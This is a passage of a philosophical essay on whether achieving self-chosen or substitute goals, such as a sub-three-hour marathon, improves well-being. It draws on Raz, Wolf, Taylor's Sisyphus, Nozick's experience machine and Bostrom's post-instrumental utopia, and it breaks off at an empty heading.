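This explains a lot of our unease, but it also causes trouble for anyone who thinks the runner gained by succeeding. Heathwood lists achievement as one of the scales separate from welfare, so a hedonist can say that the runner achieved more than her mistimed partner but was no better off for it. If we explain our unease by appealing to a different scale, we need a reason not to explain the runner's apparent gain in the same way. Heathwood has one, since the runner got something she wanted and her partner didn't, but a hedonist won't accept that getting what you want is good for you unless you enjoy it.

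Bruckner is slightly stricter than Heathwood. He thinks that satisfying a desire benefits a person only if she could, if asked, explain what appeals to her about its object in a way that other people can understand. He takes this idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who asked what someone could mean by simply wanting a saucer of mud. The grass counter meets this condition if he can say that counting is soothing, like a walk on the beach, or that it has taught him to see how the blades differ. A man who knocks down icicles meets it if he can say that he loves to hear them crash. Other people needn't share the taste. But if a man says that he "just likes" counting grass, and can't say whether it is pleasant or interesting or anything else, Bruckner concludes that counting isn't good for him.

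Bruckner applies the same test to ordinary desires. If a woman who watches the sunset every evening can say only that she was brought up to do it, he thinks watching it does nothing for her well-being. That is plausible if she does it from habit. He also says that a walk on the beach isn't good for a woman who wants to take it but can't say why, and can't confirm any explanation that others suggest. This is less plausible, because she may be benefiting from something she can't put into words, and a more fluent person with the same desire shouldn't get more out of the same walk.

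A person who explains why she wants something may seem to want it only as a means. If the grass counter counts because it is soothing, perhaps he really wants to be soothed. Bruckner replies that the pleasure of a walk in the park can be part of the walk, rather than something the walk produces. Similarly, the runner could say that the difficulty of a three-hour marathon is part of what she wants. But if she says only that she needed something to work at, she has explained why she wanted a goal, not what appeals to her about this one. Someone who has just picked a substitute goal may have no better answer yet.

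Raibley asks how firmly the person identifies with the goal. His view also lets the grass counter benefit, as long as counting is a settled part of who he is. It would exclude most passing whims, however well the person could explain them. The man discussed at the start sets himself fifty trivial targets a day and is delighted by each one. Heathwood's simple theory counts every target he wants to hit for its own sake, and Bruckner's test counts every one he can explain. Raibley's approach would count few if any, because the man has forgotten them by the next morning.

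That seems the best of these answers for substitute goals, because it treats a goal that someone has lived with for years differently from one she has just made up. But identifying firmly with a goal can also be a misfortune. Raibley takes seriously the objection that people may hold values out of line with their physical and emotional needs. A dancer may identify completely with being thin, for example. A defender of his approach could say that starving herself does her some good in one respect and much more harm in others, which would bring the approach close to Keller's position on the gravel.

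### Effort and sacrifice

Keller says that, as far as the benefit of achieving goals is concerned, your life will go best if you choose goals that you will achieve and that will take as much effort as possible. This supports substitute goals more strongly than most views do. It implies that a retired man with nothing to do could improve his life by finding the most laborious task he was sure to finish.

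Portmore thinks Keller is wrong to give effort such importance. He imagines choosing between reading the complete works of Hemingway and those of Tolstoy, which he supposes are equally long and rewarding. Hemingway's come in more volumes, and the library lends only five books at a time, so reading them takes more trips. On Keller's view, the extra effort is a reason to choose Hemingway, and would also be a reason to do simple sums on paper when a calculator is available. The extra work in these cases is tedious but doesn't make the task harder, so Portmore can deny that it adds value and still accept that difficulty does.

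Portmore suggests that what matters is how much a person has given up. In his example, two Olympic athletes, Fred and Greg, live at the same training centre, do the same training and push themselves equally hard. Fred is a loner who would rather train than do anything else, and would be there even if he had no chance of a medal. Greg dislikes training and hates being away from his wife and children, and puts up with it only because he might win. Portmore thinks that Greg has more to gain from a medal and more to lose from failure. If Greg fails, he should have stayed at home, whereas Fred has nothing to regret. Since they put in equal effort, effort can't explain the difference.

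Most readers will probably feel that Greg has more at stake in the race. This may be partly because they think he deserves the medal more, which is different from thinking it would do him more good. He may also be more bitterly disappointed if he loses. But even if neither man learned his result, it would still seem sad in a special way that Greg had missed his children's early years for nothing.

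Portmore calls the idea behind this the Not-for-Naught View. On this view, a sacrifice makes a life go less badly if it leads to something the person would have been willing to make it for. Success can at most make up for the sacrifice. Otherwise people could benefit by making themselves miserable for the sake of some goal and then reaching it. So on this view Greg has a reason to want to win once he has left home, but no reason to leave. If a medal would make him better off than he would have been with his family, the extra benefit must come from something else, such as the difficulty of winning it. Portmore allows for this possibility, and also that Fred may gain from winning.

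The view has a surprising result for goals that people adopt in order to have something to pursue. Portmore considers prisoners of war who risk their lives to build a bridge over the River Kwai, which their own side destroys as soon as it is finished. If they wanted to feel like human beings rather than caged animals, their sacrifices weren't in vain. Similarly, if the runner's partner gave up weekends with her friends because she needed something to work at, and would have done so even knowing she would finish in 3:00:20, her sacrifices achieved their purpose. They would be in vain only if she had come to care about the time so much that nothing else could have made them worthwhile.

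Portmore's view also gives people a reason to continue a project because of what they have already put into it. Economists usually call this the sunk-cost fallacy, since nothing we do now can recover what we have put in. Portmore replies that later events can change what an earlier sacrifice contributes to a life. He may be right, but this reason is dangerous for a runner who has trained for three years and now has a stress fracture. If she keeps training and fails, both the training and the further damage to her leg will have been for nothing.

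### Creating desires in order to satisfy them

Fred and Greg already have their goals. But if satisfying a desire is good for a person, it seems we could make people better off by giving them desires that are easy to satisfy.

Parfit's example of a drug addict shows what is wrong with this view. The addict has an unlimited free supply of a drug that gives him no pleasure. If we simply add up satisfied desires, each morning's injection makes his life better because it satisfies his desire for the drug.

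Keller's view handles this version of the case fairly well, because an injection takes so little effort that getting it would bring the addict almost no benefit. But suppose the addict has to climb a hill for two hours to reach the drug. If effort increases the benefit, he gains more from each injection, although most of us would think the offer had become worse. Portmore can say that the climb is a sacrifice, and that getting the drug at best makes up for it.

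Parfit suggested counting only "global" desires, which Heathwood describes as desires about one's whole life or a largish part of it. Most people, comparing the two lives as wholes, would prefer the one without the drug. On a global theory, satisfying the addict's morning cravings therefore doesn't benefit him, and he is worse off for having them. Reaching the fifty trivial targets doesn't benefit the man either, unless he wants a life full of such targets.

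Counting only global desires does not exclude the grass counter's goal, because he wants to spend his whole life counting grass. It may also exclude too much. A woman who wants to finish this morning's crossword may have no view about the place of crosswords in her life. If finishing it is good for her, a global theorist has to find a broader desire that it serves, such as a wish for days with small pleasures in them.

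Heathwood later suggested a different way to handle the case of the addict, which is to count only desires whose objects truly appeal to the person. But if a drug made its user delight in the injections, the desire for them would still count.

In the 1990s, the German philosopher Christoph Fehige proposed a more drastic repair. He argued that having a desire and satisfying it is no better than never having had it, while a frustrated desire leaves a person worse off. On this view, the addict gains nothing from getting his supply, but the runner also gains nothing from achieving her goal. She is better off than her partner, who wanted to break three hours and didn't, but apart from the enjoyment and other benefits of training, she is no better off than if she had never thought of running a marathon. If Fehige is right, nobody should adopt a substitute goal for the sake of achieving it, because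 achieving it can only bring them back to where they were before they wanted it. His view also implies that a person with no desires lacks nothing, which many people will find harder to believe than that the runner gained something.

The global theory gives a stronger case that the runner benefits. Hardly anyone would accept Parfit's offer, but she took on her desire willingly and may be glad, looking back, that she did. If she prefers her life with the successful marathon to one in which she never tried, her success can count as a benefit. But this depends on what she prefers about that life. If she would be just as glad of those four years had she finished in 3:00:20, her preference is for the running, and breaking three hours does nothing more to satisfy it.

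## The view that only worthwhile goals count

Keller gives the example of Bill, who sets out to publish a novel and succeeds. Keller thinks this success makes Bill better off because he has imposed his will on the world. Most people will agree that Bill gained something, but most also think that publishing a novel is worth doing. In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf (2007) imagines a man who lives to make handwritten copies of *War and Peace*. He imposes his will on the world as much as Bill does, but it is much less clear that finishing another copy does him any good. One explanation is that achieving a goal benefits a person only if the goal is worth pursuing.

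### Why people adopt their goals

The best argument for this view starts from what the person herself wanted. Joseph Raz, an Israeli moral and legal philosopher, made it in his chapter on personal well-being in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). People adopt a goal because they think something about it makes it worth pursuing, and they don't want to go on pursuing it if they are wrong about that. So a person who achieves a worthless goal has not got what she wanted.

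Suppose a woman campaigns for ten years for a statue of a man she believes sheltered refugees during a war. The town puts up the statue, and she dies without learning that he had handed the refugees over to the police. She achieved her goal, so Keller has to say that her success was good for her. Raz can say that it did her little or no good, since she wanted the statue only because she thought the man deserved one.

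Raz applied the argument to whole lives. He thought that someone who spends all his time gambling, even successfully, has a less successful life than a farmer who looks after his livestock, other things being equal. He allowed that the two might serve their self-interest equally well, but he meant more by well-being than self-interest. In *The role of well-being*, Raz (2004) describes well-being as a wholehearted and successful pursuit of valuable relationships and goals.

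The argument is convincing about the statue, but it shows less than Raz needs. The campaigner had a false belief about her goal, but the runner has none about hers. The runner never thought it important for anyone to be across a line within three hours. She probably thought that running so far so fast was a fine thing to do, and if she was right, she got what she wanted. A man who does jigsaws to fill his evenings expects even less from his goal, and the jigsaws do fill his evenings. So Raz's argument shows that people lose something when their goals lack the worth they saw in them, but not that a goal must have further worth that the person never supposed it had.

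Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, develops Raz's idea in a way that applies more directly to substitute goals. He holds that success in an aim contributes to a person's well-being if she actually has the aim and it is rational, meaning that nothing about it gives her good reason to revise or abandon it. Nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, so it matters which aims a person has adopted.

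Scanlon considers someone who adopts an aim only because he could easily fulfil it and would then have fulfilled an aim. He thinks that, in general, this is a bad reason and success adds nothing to the person's well-being. He makes an exception for someone so depressed that even a trivial success would improve his condition. On this view, the man who sets himself fifty trivial targets a day gains only delight from hitting them.

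The runner, by contrast, chose her goal because she wanted something to work at, which an easy target wouldn't have given her. She may also have wanted to run well. Scanlon's rule excludes a goal only when the person has no better reason for it, so hers can still count.

For Scanlon, how much she gained would depend on whether the marathon was part of a larger goal. He says that on a seaside holiday he might aim to swim every day or to show his child an unusual bird. These aims are rational, but success in them hardly affects how well his life goes. Success counts for much more in what Raz calls comprehensive goals, such as being a good parent or succeeding in a profession, and in the smaller goals that serve them. The three-hour marathon therefore matters a good deal if it belongs to a long attempt to become a good runner, but if it stands alone, it is more like four years of holiday swimming.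 Scanlon also thinks that success in worthwhile aims often brings a further good. Having real friends is good for a person beyond the success of achieving that aim, and he says the same of achieving various forms of excellence.

### Three versions of Sisyphus

In the Greek myth, the gods condemned Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill forever, and each time he reached the top, the stone rolled back down. Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, argues that this existence is meaningless because nothing ever comes of the work, not because of the pain and effort, and that it would be just as meaningless if the stone were a pebble.

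Taylor then changes the story in two ways. In one version, the gods take pity on Sisyphus and put a substance in his veins that makes him want to roll stones more than anything else. The stone still rolls back, but he now has the life he wants. In the other, Sisyphus still hates rolling stones, but the stones stay at the top and become part of a beautiful and lasting temple he very much wants to build.

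Taylor ranks the Sisyphus who loves rolling the stone far above the one who builds a temple. The temple seems to give Sisyphus the point that his labour lacked, but once he finishes it, he has nothing left to do except look at it for eternity, which Taylor calls a picture of "infinite boredom". Most human achievements crumble anyway, he says, and the act of building gave the builders' lives meaning. Similarly, he argues that it would be no kindness to put migrating birds in a cage with plenty of food, because flying is what counts for them.

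This comparison is unfair because Taylor's temple builder hates his work and has nothing to do after it, while the other Sisyphus loves his work and never runs out of it. Suppose instead that Sisyphus enjoys building temples and can start another when he finishes one. Most people would surely prefer this life to either of the two Taylor describes. Taylor might answer that these temples will fall down too. But if a temple stands for five hundred years, people can pray in it and admire it for all that time, whereas rolling the stone benefits no one else.

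Wolf thinks that the Sisyphus who loves his stone is still missing something. He already feels as fulfilled as anyone could, so what he lacks must have to do with his activity. She suspects that the gods have harmed him in one respect. To be fulfilled by rolling a stone, he must either see something in it that isn't there or have become too dull to notice how pointless it is. She finds the first more likely, because people who find an activity fulfilling see it as good in some way, whereas they can enjoy a ripe peach without seeing it that way.

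She also thinks a worthwhile activity doesn't make a person's life more meaningful unless the person cares about it. Suppose Sisyphus's stone, without his knowing it, scares away vultures that would otherwise attack a nearby village. His work is now useful, but its usefulness doesn't make his life more meaningful if he doesn't care about the village.

Wolf concludes that a life is meaningful when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can do something about it. On her account, the temple builder would come closest of Taylor's three to a meaningful life while he is building, because he cares about something worth having and works to produce it. He finds the work dreadful, but that needn't count against him, since Wolf points out that people accept a lot of stress and pain in projects that fulfil them, such as training for a triathlon. Once he can only sit and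 look, he no longer meets her condition, so she can agree with Taylor about the boredom and still reject his ranking.

Taylor himself later took a different view, claiming in *The Meaning of Life (III)*, an essay for the magazine *Philosophy Now*, that only creative lives are meaningful. On this view, someone who keeps rolling the same stone up the same hill does not have a meaningful life, however much he loves the task, because he creates nothing.

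In a comment published with Wolf's lectures in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), Nomy Arpaly doubts that we need objective worth to explain our reaction to Wolf's cases, which include a woman whose world revolves around her goldfish. According to Arpaly, no normal adult gets full satisfaction in life from keeping a goldfish, and we don't believe people who say they do. If she is right, we may pity the goldfish lover because we doubt that she is really fulfilled, not because goldfish are unworthy of her. The same doubt may affect our view of Sisyphus, even though Taylor tells us to suppose that he is content.

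Robert Adams's example of Claus von Stauffenberg, the German officer who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944, matters more for the runner. The plot failed and cost hundreds of lives, including Stauffenberg's, but Adams finds Stauffenberg's life extremely meaningful. Adams grants that success can add to a life's meaning, as when someone finishes a big book before she dies. But if people can find so much meaning in projects that fail, most of it must come from caring about something good and acting on it. The runner's partner did that as much as the runner did. Wolf's account is therefore more useful for judging whether four years of running were worthwhile than whether the last forty seconds were.

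Wolf is writing about meaning, which she distinguishes from both happiness and morality. She thinks a fully successful life includes meaning, but she finds nothing wrong with an occasional sudoku. Someone could agree with her that sudokus give life no meaning and still think solving one is slightly good for the person who does it.

### Combining caring and worth

Philosophers call a theory of well-being "hybrid" if it gives a role both to the person's attitudes and to value that doesn't depend on them. In most hybrid theories, something is good for a person only if the person has a favorable attitude toward it and it has this independent value. *On the Objectivity of Welfare* (Sarch 2009) discusses theories that use worth to adjust the value of what a person enjoys or wants. Derek Parfit, Stephen Darwall, Robert Adams and Fred Feldman have all defended versions based on enjoyment.

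An adjusted theory might score how much a person cares about a goal from 0 to 10, score the goal's worth from 0 to 1, and multiply the two. If the runner cares about her time at 9 and its worth is 0.2, she gains 1.8 from success. A scientist who has lost most of her interest in malaria might care about her vaccine at only 3, but if its worth is 0.9, she gains 2.7. In this invented example, the scientist gains more than the runner even though she cares less about her goal. If the worth of the runner's goal is zero, she gains nothing from success, however much she cares.

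*The Disjunctive Hybrid Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden 2017) argues that it is a mistake to require both conditions. On this theory, something is good for a person if she cares about it enough and in the right way, if it has the right kind of value apart from her attitudes, or both. The runner can therefore gain from breaking three hours even if the goal has no worth. If running fast is good in itself, her partner's faster cousin, who ran 2:50 as a favour and never thought about it again, also gained something.

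So the two kinds of hybrid theory can agree about the hours of training but disagree about the mistimed partner. If both conditions are necessary and a round number has little worth, she lost little, but if caring is enough, she may have lost a great deal.

Sarch's main objection to adjusted theories gives some support to separating the conditions. A pleasant life without any worthwhile successes still seems to contain some welfare, and so does a joyless life full of them. But a theory that multiplies desire by worth implies that the first life contains no welfare, and one that multiplies enjoyment by worth implies the same about the second. Sarch therefore proposes a theory with happiness and success as separate components.

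But the pleasant life shows only that enjoyment is good without worthwhile success, and Van Weelden's case for the runner requires that success is good even when the goal isn't worthwhile. His theory also implies that the man who copies *War and Peace* benefits from finishing each copy, if he cares about it in the right way. Anyone who agreed with Wolf about Sisyphus will find that hard to accept, though anyone who agreed with Taylor will welcome it.

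### What gives a goal worth

If a goal's worth matters, we need to know what makes a goal worthwhile. The most obvious answer is that it benefits other people. The scientist's vaccine easily meets this standard, and the retired engineer's steam pump may meet it if visitors enjoy seeing it run. The three-hour marathon and the daily crossword do not meet it.

But helping others can't be the only standard for a worthwhile goal, because people who have been helped still need something worth doing. Suits made much the same argument about necessary work. Wolf also objects that if a goldfish's comfort is too trivial to give its owner's life meaning, it seems strange that the fish's comfort should become important once all her neighbours are worried about it too.

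Many more substitute goals are worthwhile if beauty and knowledge count. A composer whose meals are delivered to her door can write a beautiful quartet even if nobody asked for one. The engineer may find out how Victorian mechanics sealed a piston, and a coin collector may learn how Roman mints debased their silver. A collector who only wants to fill the last gap in an album has a less worthwhile goal. The knowledge must also be at least somewhat important or interesting, since otherwise it would be worth spending a year finding out how many blades of grass are on a lawn.

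A further standard comes from the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, who described "practices" in *After Virtue* (1981). A practice is a complex, cooperative activity, established in a society, with its own standards of excellence. Chess and farming are practices, but playing noughts and crosses or planting turnips is not. People who try to meet the standards of a practice can achieve goods internal to it, which nobody can get in any other way.

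MacIntyre explained internal goods with the example of a clever child who doesn't much want to learn chess. An adult offers the child sweets for playing, and more for winning. As long as the child wants only the sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. In time he may come to enjoy a kind of analysis and strategic imagination that he can find only in chess and games like it, and cheating would then deprive him of what he enjoys. The sweets are an external good, like money and fame, which people can also get in other ways. One person's gain in external goods is typically another's loss, whereas a player who finds a new way to attack enriches the game for everyone who plays it.

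Many substitute goals pass this test, because people have built practices around them. The prisoner's chess passes, and distance running very probably does, with its standards of pacing and preparation. The man's fifty daily targets don't, since he invents them each morning and nobody could say what pursuing them well would involve. Jigsaws are a doubtful case. But MacIntyre's standard supports the value of running well more than the value of finishing in under three hours, since the runner's partner met the standards of good running almost as well as the runner did.

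Breaking three hours in a marathon is important because other runners know what it means, whereas a runner aiming for 2 hours, 58 minutes and 13 seconds would have to explain why. Raz thought that most comprehensive goals depend on "social forms" in a similar way. Anyone with eyesight can look at birds, but a person can be a birdwatcher only in a society that recognises something like birdwatching as a pastime. Nearly any established hobby meets this standard, including coin collecting and crosswords.

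That may count too many goals as worthwhile. People also race lawn mowers and hold speed-eating contests, and Wolf isn't sure whether these merit the time and money people put into them. She says that if one person can be wrong about what is valuable, so can five thousand. Social meaning explains why the runner has a three-hour mark to aim at, but it doesn't follow that she should spend four years pursuing it.

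Wolf herself would probably count the runner's goal as worthwhile. She thinks activities are better candidates for giving life meaning if they are useful, or if they are challenging and develop a person's abilities. Her examples of worthwhile effort include trying to excel as a runner, a cellist or a pastry chef. But she also suggests that an activity's worth should be in some proportion to what a person puts into it. Perhaps the goldfish's comfort has value, but not enough to build a life around. By the same reasoning, running a three-hour marathon could justify four years of early mornings but not the end of a marriage.

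### Elitism and arbitrariness

Philosophers who rank goals may be ranking their own tastes. Wolf thinks well of philosophy but calls endless crosswords worthless as a source of meaning. A retired miner who does the crossword every day might question her right to decide that.

Wolf answers that no one in particular decides what is worthwhile. She thinks philosophers have no special expertise in the matter, and that everyone improves their judgement by comparing experiences and learning about other ways of life. She admits that her examples reflect her middle-class American values, and she includes analytic philosophy, cheerleading and ultimate Frisbee among the activities whose value people can reasonably dispute. She is inclined to think that if many people have valued something over a long period, it is valuable. The miner could object that crosswords would then be valuable, since a great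 many people have valued them for a century.

The worry about elitism can also support a standard of worth. Wolf imagines Bob Dylan's mother telling him that he was wasting his time with that guitar. If nothing were worth more than anything else, she couldn't have been wrong. A standard of worth also doesn't require everyone to live the same way. Scanlon points out that people can have very different rational aims, so a potter and a geologist can each succeed in goals that the other doesn't want to pursue.

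The charge of arbitrariness is harder to answer, because Wolf has no theory of what makes things worthwhile. She considers the idea that something is valuable if a sufficiently rational, sensitive and well-informed judge would value it. But if the judge's approval makes the thing valuable, we can ask why an imaginary person's approval should count for more than our own. If the judge merely recognises value that is already there, we still don't know what value is. Wolf calls this an unsolved problem. She still thinks that people make mistakes about worth and sometimes discover this for themselves. For example, a young lawyer who thought his defence of a corporate client was noble may come to see that it wasn't.

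This shows that the question of worth makes sense, but it doesn't settle how much the runner gained. The vaccine and the fifty trivial targets are clear cases under almost any standard. The marathon, like most hobbies that people take up to have something to pursue, is worthwhile under some standards but not others.

### Kaczynski's firewood

Kaczynski's test and the standard of worth often give opposite results. Hirohito's marine biology fails Kaczynski's test, but if knowledge of marine animals is worth having, the work was worthwhile whether or not Hirohito needed it. The doctor who would have been happy as a hunter also fails the test, though curing children is clearly a worthwhile goal.

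The results also differ in the other direction, as with the firewood Kaczynski cut to keep warm. Wolf thinks that looking after oneself is sensible and worthwhile, but that it doesn't give life meaning if it benefits nobody else and produces nothing else of value. So on her view, the work Kaczynski found most purposeful would add nothing to the meaning of his life, while the mathematics he gave up might have added a great deal.

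Kaczynski compared young mathematicians to a contented block-stacker, who closely resembles Taylor's Sisyphus with the substance in his veins. The comparison is fair only if the mathematicians' theorems are worth no more than the blocks. Kaczynski looked at the mathematicians' motive, but someone who judges goals by their worth would have to look at the theorems.

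## Whether effort counts when the result could be had without it

Suppose a mathematician spends ten years proving a theorem that is well worth having. In one version, a colleague fills a hole in the proof before publication without telling her, and she dies believing that the work was all hers. In another, the whole proof is hers, but a computer available to her could have produced it overnight. The theorem is worth the same either way. How much she gained depends on whether an achievement must be what the person believes it to be, and whether it matters that she could have had the result without the work.

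### Nozick's machines

Hurka took the experience machine from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined its user floating in a tank and having experiences she has chosen from a large library. Every two years she comes out briefly to choose the next two years' experiences, but inside the tank she doesn't know she is there. Nozick thought we would refuse to live like this because we want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. He thought we also want to be a certain sort of person, and that there would be no answer to whether someone long in the tank was brave or kind. His third reason was that the machine would confine us to a world no deeper than people can construct.

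Nozick then imagined other machines that supply what the experience machine lacks. A transformation machine turns the user into whatever sort of person she wants to be. A result machine produces in the real world any result she would have produced herself. Someone who used all three could be brave, have wonderful experiences and leave the world a malaria vaccine, but she wouldn't have made the vaccine. Nozick was most disturbed that these machines would live our lives for us.

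In 1989 he added an example without a machine. An artist takes pride in his work and never finds out that his friends and the critics only pretend to admire it and snicker behind his back. A hedonist has to say his life is as good for him as that of an equally happy artist whose friends are sincere. A desire theorist can say he is worse off, because he wanted real admiration.

But desire theory gives a different answer for people who want only the feeling. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that a minority would like to enter the tank, and that the standard desire theory implies their lives would go better there. Nozick rejected this. He held that we desire a connection with reality because it is important, so it matters even for people who don't desire it.

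### Whether people just prefer the life they have

When the philosopher Dan Weijers asked 79 people Nozick's original question, only 16% said they would plug in. Many philosophers have taken reactions like this to refute hedonism. Critics reply that people may simply dislike giving up the life they know, a tendency psychologists call status quo bias.

The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by reversing the choice. He asked students to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine and could leave it. When they would be in a maximum-security prison if they left, 87% preferred to stay. Even when they would be millionaires in Monaco, only half chose to leave. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard again argues that status quo bias may explain the reluctance to plug in, and adds risk aversion as another possible cause.

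Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, objects that the reversed choice has the same fault, because the machine is now the life people know. Weijers had tried to avoid this problem by asking about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Of 82 people, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine. But Boris had enjoyed himself far more in the machine, so someone who values both pleasure and reality could reasonably choose the machine for him.

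Rowland therefore made the two lives equally happy and asked 81 people what would be best for Boris. Seventy-three chose the real life. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy criticises Rowland for not letting people answer that the lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. The encyclopedia's more damaging criticism is that even someone who is almost sure that only pleasure matters should pick the real life when they lose nothing by doing so, in case reality matters too. So Rowland's result may show that people think reality has some value for Boris, but it can't show how much.

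These objections apply less to the runner's case than to the tank. Neither she nor her mistimed partner has to give up a familiar life, and no frightening technology is involved. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that we prefer real lives partly because they do more good for others, but a marathon time does others no good whether or not the clock is right. The point about choices that require no sacrifice still applies. Other things being equal, we may prefer to have really broken three hours and still think it matters very little.

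### Achievements that other people stage

Suppose a woman hires a guide to help her climb a mountain. She believes she climbed the last wall by her own strength, but the guide was secretly pulling on the rope the whole way. She is on the real summit and enjoys the view. A hedonist will say she has lost nothing if she never finds out. A desire theorist must ask whether she wanted to be on the summit or to climb to it. On Hooker's objective list, she lacks most of an achievement and some knowledge about her own life. A perfectionist will credit the nerve and strength she used, though she used less of them than she thinks.

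If the guide had told her about the rope, she would have known the truth but wouldn't have climbed any more of the wall herself. So deception and help are separate problems. Many people climb Everest knowing that others fixed the ropes they use. That is a real achievement, but a smaller one than climbing the mountain unaided.

A rigged contest is different because the winner may have done everything she could. A tennis player might play the best match of her life in a final, unaware that her father has paid her opponent to lose. A perfectionist can give her nearly full credit for her skill, but she didn't win in the way she wanted. *High Challenge*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, is part of Fun Theory, his series of essays on what would make a very good future worth living in. He argues that a race must have real rivals and a real chance of winning or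 losing, and that runners must use their own skill and willpower rather than press a button marked "Win". He objects to someone else choosing the winner, but not to physics determining the result.

The condition that the player had a real chance of losing seems slightly too strict. Suppose her bribed opponent had agreed to throw the match only if the opponent got ahead, which never happened. The player could not have lost, but she won through her own play and the bribe had no effect. Frankfurt similarly argued in 1969 that a person can be morally responsible for an action even if someone was standing by to make him do it. The condition should be that the tennis player's own play actually produced the victory.

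Victories in virtual worlds can pass the same test. Suppose a woman leads a team in an online game and captures a castle from a team of other people. The opponents, planning and teamwork are real, even though the castle is not. One reader commenting on *High Challenge* mentions that raids in *World of Warcraft* can involve up to 40 players, with strategy and preparation beforehand. If the woman's goal was to beat the other team at the game, she achieved it, just as someone does who wins a chess game on a screen. She would be mistaken about her achievement only if she thought the castle was real, or if her opponents were programs that someone had set up to lose.

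Nozick considered a machine that gives everyone matching parts of the same illusion and still found it objectionable, though perhaps less so. But he thought people on the machine wouldn't make choices. The players make their own choices and know what kind of world they are in, so most of his objection doesn't apply to them.

### Three runners with the same twenty miles

In all these cases the question was whether the person really did what she thought she did. But someone may have done it without needing to. Imagine three men who run the same twenty miles of hill road in the same time. A messenger carries a warning to a village below a failing dam, because the phones are dead and no car can get through. A racer runs the road on another day, when he could have driven, because he has entered a race. A mistaken messenger thinks he is bringing the villagers the warning, but they heard it on the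 radio an hour before he set out.

The messenger saved lives and the racer did not, but the racer got what he wanted. The mistaken messenger was as brave as the messenger and ran just as far, and people may admire him just as much, but he ran to save the village and saved nobody. By Raz's reasoning, he has gained less than he thinks, because he would have stayed at home if he had known about the radio. He may well have gained less than the racer too, although nobody needed either of them to run. So the mistaken messenger's loss comes from being wrong about why he was running, and the lack of need can't explain it on its own.

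The mistaken messenger is also a problem for Kaczynski, who found cutting firewood fulfilling solely because he needed the fuel. If the villagers thank the mistaken messenger and never mention the radio, he will feel everything felt by a messenger whose message was needed. So even if needed work is more satisfying, the satisfaction may come from believing that people need it.

Now suppose a second man left ten minutes after the messenger with the same warning, and would have arrived in time. The village would have been safe without the messenger, but he delivered the warning, and people left their houses because of it. Few would say he gained much less because somebody was running behind him. Most good work is like this. If a surgeon falls ill, another usually operates, but this doesn't make the first surgeon's successful operations worthless. Contributing to a good result seems to matter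 more than being indispensable to it.

The messenger also wouldn't want the village to depend on him. If he has a working radio, he ought to use it and give up the run. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a scientist who has worked on cancer for twenty years when an alien offers to sell her a cure for thirty dollars. She should take it, because one patient's suffering outweighs any fun she would have had solving the problem. But like Suits, he thinks that goals of this kind run out once people achieve them, so people eventually need goals that are good to pursue and not just good to achieve.

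### Bostrom's solved world

In *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) supposes that people have developed superintelligent machines safely and used them well, so that no practical purpose requires human effort. He calls this condition "post-instrumental". Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that it goes further than most utopias, which still have scarcity and sickness but handle them better.

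Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia* sets out Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all paid work. Bostrom thinks people could cope with this by developing a leisure culture, with education for hobbies, conversation, sport and the arts. A retired miner already lives somewhat like this. In deep redundancy, machines also make the effort in leisure unnecessary. Tiny robots could condition a person's body while she sleeps, so she wouldn't need to run to get fit, and a machine could edit Italian into her brain, so she wouldn't need to study it.

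The runner would therefore no longer have reason to train for side benefits such as fitness, which she could get while she slept. But if her goal was to run a marathon in under three hours on legs she had trained herself, no machine could achieve it for her.

Bostrom offers five layers of defence against emptiness in his utopia. People there could feel great pleasure and have richer experiences than ours, including of beauty. They could also be active for the sake of the activity, adopt artificial purposes (ones created to give people something to do), and have purposes that come from their relationships and culture. The first two don't involve achieving anything, so they will fully satisfy a hedonist but not someone who thinks the artist with insincere friends is missing something.

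The Independent's example of an artificial purpose, or substitute goal, is climbing Everest, which nobody inherently needs to do. In Bostrom's world, human nature would also be malleable, so a person who couldn't bring herself to care about a mountain could presumably have a machine make her care. She would then be much like Taylor's Sisyphus, who loved stones because of a substance in his veins, although a mountain is a better thing to love.

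### Purposes that come from other people

Other people can make a person's effort necessary even when machines can do everything. Suppose a man's sister wants a scarf that he has knitted himself. A machine could make a warmer scarf, but he wouldn't have knitted it. His purpose comes from her wish rather than being invented to fill his time, and he fails if he buys a scarf and tells her he made it. In Bi's *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (2025), Bostrom mentions priests and politicians as examples of jobs that people may want a human to do even if a machine could do them equally well.

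Bostrom expects relationships to be one of the more plausible sources of purpose. If a robot could replace a child's father and do everything at least as well, without anyone noticing, he says something would still be lost, because part of what people value is continuing a relationship with a particular person. The father can't hand over the task without changing what the task is.

This seems to be Bostrom's best defence, but it depends on the other person's wish being sincere. If the sister asks for a scarf only because her brother looks bored, she has given him an artificial purpose and hidden that from him. He is then rather like the mistaken messenger, though he wouldn't be if she would truly treasure the scarf. There may also be too little of this kind of work, since a sister needs a limited number of scarves and a grown child may not want much parenting.

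Love of a person can also make someone's effort welcome even when it isn't necessary. A comment on *High Challenge* describes a man in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels who waits on tables and cleans up in a café. Machines could do the work, but he enjoys serving people. He contributes something because his customers get their drinks from him, even though they would have got them anyway.

### Objections to Bostrom

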